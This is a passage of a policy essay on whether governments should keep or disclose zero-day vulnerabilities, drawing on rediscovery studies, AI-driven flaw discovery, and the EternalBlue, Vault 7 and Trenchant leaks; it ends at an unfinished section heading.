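Most of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the kind of flaw each team counted. BUSBY kept flaws that its experts could turn into working exploits, and about 60 per cent of them were in closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. Herr's team used software makers' databases, which contain every serious flaw that anyone reported in open-source programs, including flaws that many people could have spotted. Easier flaws seem to attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr's team that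 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws had a duplicate, against 28.1 per cent in the next category down. The studies also matched different pairs of finders. Herr's team counted any two people who reported the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart counted cases in which the public found a flaw that one skilled private group, BUSBY, already had.

A government needs to know how often its rivals find the vulnerabilities it is keeping, and neither team measured that. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that how often zero-days become public is not quite what worries critics of retention. Ablon and Bogart could not get a rival's collection to compare with BUSBY's, so they assumed that public discoveries could stand in for one, and they called that assumption weak.

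The effect of rediscovery depends on who finds the flaw. If the maker or a friendly researcher finds it, a patch follows, so the agency loses its tool and the public is safer. If a foreign service finds it, that service will also keep quiet, and the agency may never learn that it shares the secret. Both 2017 studies mostly count the harmless discoveries, those made by makers and friendly researchers.

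The only direct evidence about an American stock of vulnerabilities came from a leak, when hackers published a set of NSA tools. Someone else had already been exploiting one of five serious flaws in the set, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues advise treating this 20 per cent rediscovery rate sceptically, because nobody knows how the five flaws compare with the rest of the stock.

### From a yearly rate to a longer risk

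A small yearly risk adds up. Let *r* be the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw in a given year. The flaw then stays secret for one year with probability 1 − *r* and, if *r* does not change, for *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. The chance of rediscovery within *T* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

| Yearly rate *r* | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
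| 5.7% | 5.7% | 25% | 44% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The top row uses RAND's yearly figure. Fifteen per cent lies within the range that Herr's team found, and 50 per cent is a guess at what might happen if many rivals searched with strong AI. RAND's average lifespan implies a yearly rate of 13.5 per cent, at which slightly more than half of retained flaws would be gone within five years.

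The formula simplifies by treating each year alike. More than 60 per cent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first, and Ablon and Bogart found that when others discovered a flaw, they often did so within the first year. One likely reason is that people find the easy flaws early, so those that remain are harder to find.

Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, found another reason in the way programmers revise their work. A flaw can disappear when a developer rewrites the faulty line, perhaps without noticing that anything was wrong. Lohn compared successive versions of Firefox and two other open-source projects, and fitted the share of code that had changed after *n* new versions to this equation:

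*P* = *A*(1 − e^(−*λn*))

Here *A* is the share of the code that developers will eventually change, and *λ* sets how fast they change it. For Firefox's C++ code, *A* was 78 per cent, so developers would probably never change about a fifth of the lines. A well-hidden flaw in one of those lines would survive any number of new versions. Lohn concludes that the longer a flaw has been in the code, the more likely it is to remain.

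That could reassure an agency only while people keep searching in the same way. Programmers and older tools had missed the FreeBSD flaw for years, but this did not indicate whether a new kind of search would find it.

### A rule for keeping a flaw another year

The American board reviews its retained flaws every year, so its decision is whether to keep each one for another twelve months. A simple rule covers the main considerations. Keep the flaw only if

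yearly benefit > (chance that a rival finds it + chance that someone steals it) × harm that disclosure would avert

The rule includes theft because a thief gets the flaw without having to find it. Adding the two chances double-counts the case where both happen, but this makes little difference when both are small.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency values the intelligence from one flaw at $40 million a year. If a hostile party got the flaw, attacks that a patch would have stopped would cost the public $400 million. The agency puts the chance of theft at 2 per cent a year. If rivals find 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year, the expected harm is 7.7 per cent of $400 million, or about $31 million, and the agency should keep the flaw. If they find 15 per cent, the expected harm is $68 million, and it should disclose. The expected harm equals the value of the intelligence when rivals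 find 8 per cent a year. That rate lies between RAND's yearly figure and the lowest of Herr's rates for the three large products, so two officials who agreed about everything else could reach opposite decisions because they trusted different studies.

The last term in the rule is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that disclosure would prevent, and disclosure does not protect owners who do not install the patch. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to be using is 87 days, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Yet most exploitation begins within days of the announcement, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). If late patching halved the averted harm in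 the example to $200 million, the expected harm at 15 per cent would fall to $34 million, and the agency should keep the flaw after all.

Slow patching is still a weak reason for retaining a flaw, because a patch has to come out at some point unless nobody else would ever have found the flaw. If the maker or an outside researcher finds it next year, the same race between attackers and owners begins then, and the public has been exposed for a year longer.

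In practice an agency would have trouble estimating these numbers. It receives the benefit, while hospitals and companies bear most of the harm, so it has a reason to underestimate *r*. The terms are also connected, because a popular product attracts more searchers, which raises the chance of a collision, and more users are harmed when one occurs.

### What rival states do

The rule takes the behaviour of other states as given. In *Would a "Cyber Warrior" Protect Us?* (2010), Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia modelled the choice as a game between two states, each of which can disclose the flaws it finds or save them for attack. They concluded that at least one state will choose attack, so a state that discloses cannot count on its rival to do the same.

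Ablon and Bogart's division of flaws helps explain why. A government that discloses a flaw its rival also holds protects its own citizens and deprives the rival of a weapon, but if only the government holds the flaw, disclosure gives up a weapon without reducing the rival's stock. A government that cannot tell which case it faces will tend to assume that it alone holds the flaw, which is the NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgement.

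Tristan Caulfield, Christos Ioannidis and David Pym argued in *The U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2017) that officials are really choosing when to disclose a vulnerability, although people usually describe the choice as whether to disclose it. Their model combines the considerations that Michael Daniel listed in 2014 to find the best time to disclose, and they used it to interpret the case of EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind WannaCry. The yearly rule also makes disclosure a question of timing. As an agency gets what it wants from a flaw, the benefit of keeping it another year shrinks while the risk remains, and eventually the risk outweighs the benefit.

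States could find out how much their stocks of vulnerabilities overlap without showing them to each other. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed a system for this in *EXTRUST*. Each state describes its vulnerabilities in a standard form that gives the product, the class of weakness and the faulty function. The system then looks for matches using multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data. Each state learns which of its vulnerabilities another state also holds, but learns nothing about the other state's remaining vulnerabilities.

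The designers assume that participants will cheat, so they built the system to withstand dishonesty by all but one of them. Any state can check for matches at any time, without the others' consent or a central authority. The designers hope that a state will disclose a flaw once it learns that another state has it, because the flaw is then unreliable as a weapon and a danger to the state's own country.

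The system's weak point is that it matches flaws by their descriptions. Two different flaws can produce the same description, which creates a false match, and two experts may describe one flaw differently, which hides a real match. A match also gives a state a reason to use the flaw quickly, before the other state discloses it. Even so, the comparison would supply the figure that the 2017 studies could not, at least for the states that took part and submitted honest lists.

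### What AI search does to the rate

People have found far more flaws since AI models became good at searching for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the group's figures, which show that makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard built from vulnerability databases, shows 57,883 for the first eight months of the year. Its compilers warn that the long-term rise is partly due to record-keeping, since more organisations may now issue the official identifiers that such counts rely on. That is less likely to explain a doubling between January and August.

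The number of zero-days used in attacks stayed between 60 and 100 a year for the five years through 2025, though it might have risen if rivals were finding many more of them. Google counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 the year before, TechInformed reports. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws of all kinds, already more than the 127 for the whole of 2025, but Google's analysts attribute the increase to faster attacks on dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws.

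Attackers can start using a flaw within days of its public announcement. In 2026, an AI agent built by a company called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the announcement, and five more within a week.

The products under attack also matter. According to the Zero Day Clock, exploited flaws in web publishing software have risen since 2021 from about 6 a month to nearly 26. Those in operating systems, which an intelligence agency would particularly want to break into, have risen only from 6.9 to 7.3.

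In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypasses two-factor authentication in a common administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably got in the way, and the tool's maker has since released a patch.

All of these counts omit flaws that a foreign service finds and either uses carefully or stores for later. So the 2026 figures are good evidence that criminals have not yet switched to zero-days in large numbers, but weak evidence about how much the stocks of rival states now overlap.

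If different groups search with the same AI model, there is strong reason to expect more overlap in the flaws they find. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap they measured was low partly because people searched in different ways, since automated testing tends to find different flaws from those an expert finds by reading code. That variety disappears if two intelligence services and a criminal gang all give the same code to the same model. Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that a widely available search tool is also more likely to reach malicious users.

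In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview kept returning to the same two flaws, which hints at how alike separate runs of one model can be. But the testers had supplied the flaws, so the test does not show that separate searches would discover the same ones. AI also tends to find the kind of flaws that agencies keep. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's data let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

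The argument that a rival will rarely find the same flaw depends on how many flaws there are. If a product contains *N* exploitable flaws and a rival finds *m* of them a year at random, the chance that a particular retained flaw is among them is *m*/*N*. A rival who finds 100 flaws out of 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If there are 100,000 flaws, even a rival who finds 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance. Ablon and Bogart wrote that low overlap may mean that flaws are dense, so that there is usually another one to find. Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November 2026, which suggests that the total number is large.

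If the pool of vulnerabilities were large, two parties would rarely find the same one, but an agency could also replace each one more easily, so it would lose little by disclosing one. The public would also gain little from the disclosure, as Aitel and Tait argued.

The pool argument's weak point is its assumption that rivals search at random. Any tool finds some flaws more easily than others, so people using the same tool will tend to find the same flaws first. The risk to a retained flaw therefore depends more on how easily current models can find it than on how many other flaws there are. If an agency found a flaw in an afternoon with a commercial model, that flaw is a poor candidate for retention, because any other customer could find it just as quickly. A flaw that took a specialist months to find, and that the best models miss, may stay secret until better models arrive.

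Agencies can now test part of the NOBUS judgement, which used to be guesswork. They can run the strongest available models on the affected product many times and count how often one of them finds the retained flaw. If the models find it often, the agency has good reason to disclose it. If they never find it, that result applies only to those models and those instructions, and the agency has to repeat the test whenever a stronger model comes out.

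Defenders search with the same models, which also shortens the time a vulnerability stays secret, but in a less harmful way. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, expects developers to use AI to search for vulnerabilities as they write software, eventually making code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, deSouza expects a period of serious risk while defenders repair the software already in use.

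Companies with restricted cyber models face that risk because they now hold large numbers of unpatched flaws. About 4,450 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by early November 2026 had no known patch. If all of them were real and still open, outsiders would find about 65 in the next three months at RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, or about 700 at 50 per cent a year.

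## Leaks from intelligence agencies and the damage they caused

Rivals can get a retained flaw from the agency that holds it instead of finding it themselves. Between August 2016 and November 2017, outsiders published large collections of hacking tools from two American agencies, the NSA and the CIA. Chinese groups had obtained some NSA tools even earlier, and no one announced it. The tool that caused the most damage was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows that two other countries used in worldwide attacks.

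### EternalBlue step by step

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. It is not publicly known when the agency found the flaw, but Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* places the discovery before 2014. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reports that the agency thought the flaw was dangerous enough to debate telling Microsoft, but kept using it during the debate.

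On 12 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of NSA tools. It released samples as proof, including the ones that exposed the Cisco and Fortinet flaws, and advertised more tools in January 2017. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, drawing on a Washington Post report, says that the NSA privately warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after learning of the theft. Microsoft cancelled its February patches and released the fix on 14 March.

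The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, 31 days after the patch. Microsoft said that most of the leaked exploits no longer worked on updated machines, though unsupported versions of Windows might still be vulnerable (Fortune, 2017). The company also said that only reporters had contacted it about the released material (emptywheel, 2017). That is hard to reconcile with the Post's account, unless Microsoft meant only the published files and not an earlier warning about the flaw.

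WannaCry, ransomware that locked a computer's files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It used a modified version of EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a security researcher activated its "kill switch" that evening. The United States later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Russian military hackers had hidden it in an update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and it spread from there to companies around the world.

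### How firm the damage figures are

The losses of the National Health Service (NHS) in England are the best documented. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

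The usual estimate of the attack's cost to the NHS is £92 million, from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). About £19 million of it is for lost care and £73 million for IT work, nearly all of it done after the attack. Nobody had collected the actual costs, so the department assumed that the NHS had lost 1 per cent of a week's care, and estimated the IT work from each organisation's size and how severely it was disrupted. It warned that both figures were approximate.

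*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead. It valued the lost activity at infected trusts at £5.9 million, with a likely range of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. This figure leaves out family doctors, trusts that were disrupted but not infected, and all IT costs, so it does not refute the department's estimate, but it suggests that the part for lost care may be too high. The study found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but describes mortality as a crude measure of harm to patients.

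The common estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. Information Security Buzz's *NotPetya* (2019) repeats this figure, which people often credit to the White House. But the official statement in February 2018 put the damage only at "billions of dollars", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018).

The losses that companies reported give a lower bound on the damage. The Council on Foreign Relations lists losses of $200 million to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $300 million at FedEx and about $150 million at the food company Mondelez. The drug maker Merck lost $300 million in one quarter and expected to lose about as much in the next. By the end of 2017 the security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in reported losses, and the total was still rising.

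Most victims were in Ukraine, and few of them publish accounts that foreign analysts read. The security firm ESET put Ukraine's share of the damage at 80 per cent, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If the $1.2 billion covers the other 20 per cent, the total would be $6 billion. This is only a rough check, because ESET may have been counting infected machines rather than money, but it makes $10 billion plausible. The $10 billion figure is still closer to an official's guess than to a sum of known losses.

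### Four causes of harm

Four failures contributed to this damage: the NSA kept the flaw secret, lost the exploit, and warned Microsoft late, and many computer owners did not install the patch. The damage cannot be divided among these failures, because WannaCry needed both a leaked exploit and a large number of unpatched machines, but we can still ask what would have changed without each one.

If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, when Microsoft still supported Windows XP, even old hospital equipment that ran XP could have had a patch, provided that its suppliers installed it. Everyone else would have had five years to update or replace their machines. Attackers could have studied the patch, but they would have had to write their own exploit, which was slow work at the time. By the time the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in 2017, most owners would long since have fixed the flaw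 it exploited. Early disclosure would therefore probably have prevented most of WannaCry, but some machines never get updates. About 5 per cent of NHS devices still ran Windows XP on the day of the attack, and *Ransomware*, a review of such attacks, reports that some 2,300 NHS computers still did in 2019.

Patching the flaw that EternalBlue exploited would have prevented only some of NotPetya's damage. According to SmarterMSP, NotPetya could also spread using passwords it stole from infected machines, so it reached some machines that had the patch. No one has published a reliable estimate of how much of the damage was due to EternalBlue.

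The leak gave North Korea and Russia a finished exploit. If the NSA had kept the flaw secret and protected the exploit, they would have had to find the flaw and build a reliable attack themselves. Brad Smith of Microsoft compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because anyone who downloaded EternalBlue could copy it and use it repeatedly, unlike a missile.

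The third failure was that the NSA warned Microsoft late. Seven months passed between the first Shadow Brokers announcement and the patch. If the NSA had warned Microsoft in August 2016 and the patch had come out that October, owners would have had 213 days to install it before WannaCry instead of 59. If owners patch at a steady rate with the 87-day median from the Moody's report, about 62 per cent of machines are still vulnerable after 59 days and about 18 per cent after 213. The real numbers would differ, since Moody's figure is from 2026 and some owners never patch. But the effect on WannaCry could have been larger than these percentages suggest, because a self-spreading program spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable.

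In the NSA's defence, it may not have known in August which tools were missing. The January advertisement removed much of that doubt, and emptywheel counted at least 96 days between then and the April release in which the agency could have warned Microsoft. The agency did warn Microsoft before the release. Schneier argues in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that this prevented a much worse disaster, because otherwise the Shadow Brokers would have published a working exploit before a patch existed.

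The last failure was by the owners of the infected computers. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available, and trusts could also have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly. But NHS Digital could not order a trust to act, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the advice. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

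Better information might have helped NHS trusts. NHS Digital issued 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, and a trust had little reason to suspect that one of them concerned an exploit stolen from an intelligence agency. The NSA told Microsoft how serious the flaw was but did not tell the public. In a report reproduced by Malware News, a former Pentagon official complained that no senior official had publicly stressed the danger. A public warning of that kind would have come close to admitting that the exploit was American.

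### The case for having kept it

EternalBlue was an unusually productive source of intelligence. A former NSA official described what it brought in as "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. If a rule had forced agencies to disclose every flaw, the United States would not have had that intelligence, and the public cannot know which attacks or foreign plans it revealed.

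Under the rule for keeping a flaw another year, this one would have had to be worth more than the expected harm from keeping it. At the 2 per cent yearly chance of theft used in that invented example, a possible $10 billion loss adds $200 million a year to that harm, before counting the chance that a rival finds the flaw. A tool that opened Windows networks around the world may well have been worth more than $200 million a year. But officials knew the risk, and another former NSA employee told the Post that the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable if a target turned the exploit against the United States.

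The length of time the NSA kept this flaw is harder to defend. It held the flaw far longer than the two years that even Aitel and Tait thought an agency needs, and told Microsoft only once others had it. In January 2020 the agency did report another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, which experts compared to a milder version of the EternalBlue flaw. This suggests officials had become more cautious about Windows, though one case cannot establish a change of policy.

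### The CIA's Vault 7 files

Joshua Schulte, a CIA employee, stole hacking tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, where he wrote such tools and for a time helped administer the servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April they caught him restoring access rights that they had taken away, and warned him. Schulte had secretly kept a way into one server, and on 20 April he used it to copy the unit's tool archives and delete the records of the copying. He sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

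The CIA did not notice the theft for 321 days. Its own review, the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), described daily security in the unit as "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were open to people who did not need them. The network had no effective controls on removable storage and no system for monitoring what users did. As a result, the report could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It concluded that if a hostile state had received the files and not published them, the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft.

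The network had met every security requirement the CIA set at the time. The reviewers blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of protecting them, and rules that let each unit decide how closely to police its own systems. They recommended dividing up zero-day exploits and hacking tools so that each employee could access only those their job required.

The damage figures come from the prosecution, so they warrant caution. The Justice Department put the cost to the CIA at "hundreds of millions of dollars" without publishing a breakdown, and a former CIA deputy director called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. According to IOL, the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations. At sentencing, Judge Jesse Furman said the damage was surely massive but its full extent would probably never be known (Fortune, 2024).

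No public attack on the scale of WannaCry followed the CIA leak, probably because of what WikiLeaks published, which as of October 2017 consisted of manuals and a limited amount of source code. The reviewers believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the better-protected folder containing the finished tools. The leak mainly hurt the CIA itself. The Shadow Brokers, by contrast, had published NSA exploits that others could use within weeks, and most victims of EternalBlue, one of those exploits, had no connection to the NSA.

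The first jury, in March 2020, found Schulte guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the most serious charges, according to TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*. In July 2022, a second jury convicted Schulte of the theft and the leak. In February 2024, Furman imposed a 40-year sentence, most of it for the leak and the rest for other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

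### Tools captured in use

An agency can also lose an exploit by using it, even if no one breaks into the agency's network. The agency has to send the exploit to the target's computer, and a target that records what arrives may be able to reconstruct it, even before a patch comes out.

This is the most likely explanation for a case that the security firm Symantec uncovered. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*, researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, Buckeye used a version of an NSA-linked tool against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked a school or university in Belgium. Further attacks followed in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. CBS News reported that Symantec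 knew of no targets in the United States.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools. It favored the explanation that the group rebuilt them from network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. Buckeye's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers later published, and the group seemed to have only a few of the NSA's tools, whereas someone who had broken into an NSA server would probably have taken more. Symantec thought a break-in or a disloyal insider was possible but less well supported by the evidence.

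Buckeye's attacks used two flaws then unknown to Microsoft. NSA tools also exploited one of them, which Microsoft patched in the same March 2017 update that stopped EternalBlue. The "nobody but us" judgement was wrong, because Buckeye, a Chinese group, had been using that flaw for almost a year before the update while the NSA kept it secret. Buckeye apparently discovered the other flaw itself. Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2019.

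The evidence for a second case is stronger. In 2017 the response team of the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported a Windows exploit to Microsoft, which attributed it to the Chinese group APT31. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) matched distinctive parts of this exploit, which they named Jian, to files from the Shadow Brokers' release. They concluded that APT31 had copied a 2013 American exploit in 2014 and had used the copy from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017.

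Itkin and Cohen, who worked for the security firm Check Point, believe that the Chinese group APT31 had the American files themselves and did not work only from recorded traffic. Check Point's *Jian* suggests three ways the group may have captured them: during an American attack on a Chinese target, during an attack on another network the group was watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own infrastructure. Lockheed Martin found the Jian exploit, so the group may have been using an American exploit against an American company.

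The rule for keeping a flaw left out the risk that a target captures the exploit when an agency uses it. This risk grows with every use, whereas the risk of independent discovery depends on rivals and the risk of theft depends on the agency's own security. The agency can reduce the risk of capture by using an exploit rarely and only against targets unlikely to notice, but it then collects less intelligence. The risk is narrower for AI models, because a target that captures an exploit written by a model gets that exploit but not the model's weights.

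### Detection, warning and responsibility

In all four cases, the public learned of the loss from someone outside the agency.

| Tools | Outsiders had them by | Public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA exploit copied as Jian | 2014 | 2021 | Check Point |
| NSA tools used by Buckeye | March 2016 | 2019 | Symantec |
| CIA files (Vault 7) | May 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks |
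| EternalBlue | probably August 2016 | April 2017 | Shadow Brokers |

The two losses that became public within a year did so because the people holding the files wanted publicity. Where a foreign group used the tools quietly, the loss took three years to become public in one case and about seven in the other. The NSA may have known sooner than the public did. But the table can include only losses that somebody eventually revealed, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

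When an agency is slow to discover a theft, its warning to the software's maker is also delayed. The American process has a one-day deadline for retained flaws that are under attack, but it would not have helped with Buckeye unless the NSA had noticed the attacks. A theft may not trigger the deadline if no attack is known. Agencies would do better to treat a suspected theft as a reason to disclose flaws, even before they know which files were taken.

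Agencies could also prepare for leaks. The CIA's reviewers criticised the unit for building tools without planning how to limit the damage if they got out. An agency that decides to keep a flaw could write its report to the maker the same day and store it securely. If the flaw leaked, the agency could send the report immediately, though the maker would still need weeks to produce and test a patch.

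Governments have blamed attackers and leakers more readily than they have blamed their own agencies. At a White House briefing in December 2017, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Asked how far the NSA was to blame, he replied "not at all", but conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better. He also said that the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability and modified it into a weapon, although the NSA had already built the weapon and the attackers had adapted it.

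Schulte went to prison, but no one did for the decisions that had left the CIA's files unprotected. The agency's reviewers explained that no single officer had the power to secure all its systems, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure. They also thought it unfair to blame the unit's managers at the time of the review, most of whom had arrived after the theft. The reviewers' findings became public only because prosecutors used part of the report as evidence in court, and Sen. Ron Wyden's office then obtained it in 2020. The NSA has published no comparable account of how it lost EternalBlue.

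The British hospitals had no say in the American decision to keep the flaw secret and no claim on the American government afterwards. The 2017 charter assigns no one on the review board to represent foreign users of the same software.

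## Leaks from contractors and early-warning partners

Intelligence agencies buy many of their exploits from private companies, whose staff know about the flaws before the agency does. Software makers also tell selected security firms about new flaws before releasing a patch, so that the firms can prepare protection for their customers. Anthropic's Glasswing partners are in a similar position. Contractors have leaked secrets they held, and Microsoft has suspected its early-warning partners of leaking too.

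### The manager who sold Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, finds zero-days and writes exploits for them, which it sells only to the United States government and its close allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's electronic spying agency, became its general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling the company's tools to a Russian buyer for two and a half years.

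The buyer was Operation Zero, a broker that buys exploits from researchers and sells them, mostly to governments. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the sales, based on the statement of facts filed in court. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account in the name of "John Taylor", contacted the broker and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. A contract from December 2023 promised $2 million for a single tool, in line with prices the broker had advertised. Operation Zero paid part of the money once it had confirmed that a tool worked, and more if the tool kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which nobody who downloaded the Shadow Brokers' files received.

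In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), prosecutors charged Williams with stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and passing on an eighth that summer. The contracts were worth up to $4 million and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reports that, according to prosecutors, he also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same years. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes a letter to the court in which Williams blamed burnout, depression and financial difficulties.

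The Justice Department puts the company's loss at $35 million, a figure that began as Williams's own estimate to the FBI of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay all of it. In May 2026 the court cancelled a planned hearing on the losses and ordered him to pay $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to. The companies' evidence is sealed, so outsiders cannot check the $35 million or the $10 million figure. Neither includes the harm to people the broker's customers may have hacked, or to the agencies that relied on the tools.

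That wider harm is hard to judge. When Williams pleaded guilty, a prosecutor said that foreign hackers had probably used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The department named none of the victims, and the court documents do not identify the products that the tools attacked. MeriTalk reports that, according to the Treasury, Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

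Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked the ones least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors could not show he knew the broker would resell them to a government. The last argument is weak because the broker, Operation Zero, publicly advertised that it sold to the Russian government, and Williams sold it at least one more tool after noticing that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold.

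On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the State Department and the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury also sanctioned four associates, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that this was the first time the government had used a law that allows sanctions for stealing American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any property Operation Zero has in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with it, which makes future sales harder but cannot recover the exploits already sold.

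### How an insider got past the air gap

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. An air gap is a good defence against hackers in another country but does little against a manager like Williams, who had "full access" according to prosecutors quoted in *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*. Williams copied the tools onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant, then encrypted them and sent them to the broker.

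In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of it. The investigator found no sign of a break-in, only that a former employee had once connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a subordinate, whom the company later fired. Colleagues told the man he was suspected of leaking Chrome exploits. He denies leaking them. The court documents do not address whether Williams deliberately shifted the blame, but prosecutors said he stood by while the man was blamed.

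In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, and delivered the code days before meeting the FBI. When agents asked him in July how somebody might have stolen the tools without setting off an alarm, he described the method he had used, copying them to an external drive. They confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed. Trenchant took about 30 months from the first sale to learn that it had a leak, and the FBI took another ten months to stop it.

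The CIA's reviewers recommended limiting employees to the tools their jobs require, but that might not have stopped Williams, because a general manager can claim to need all of them. Unlike Schulte, Williams did not need a hidden way in. The rule needs a second safeguard, such as a colleague's approval before anyone copies code to a drive. Trenchant should also have given the inquiry to somebody outside its management.

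Neither the charges nor the Justice Department's announcements mention anyone warning the makers of the affected software, though the theft was a good reason to warn them if the flaws were still unpatched.

### Coruna: one set of iPhone exploits, three groups

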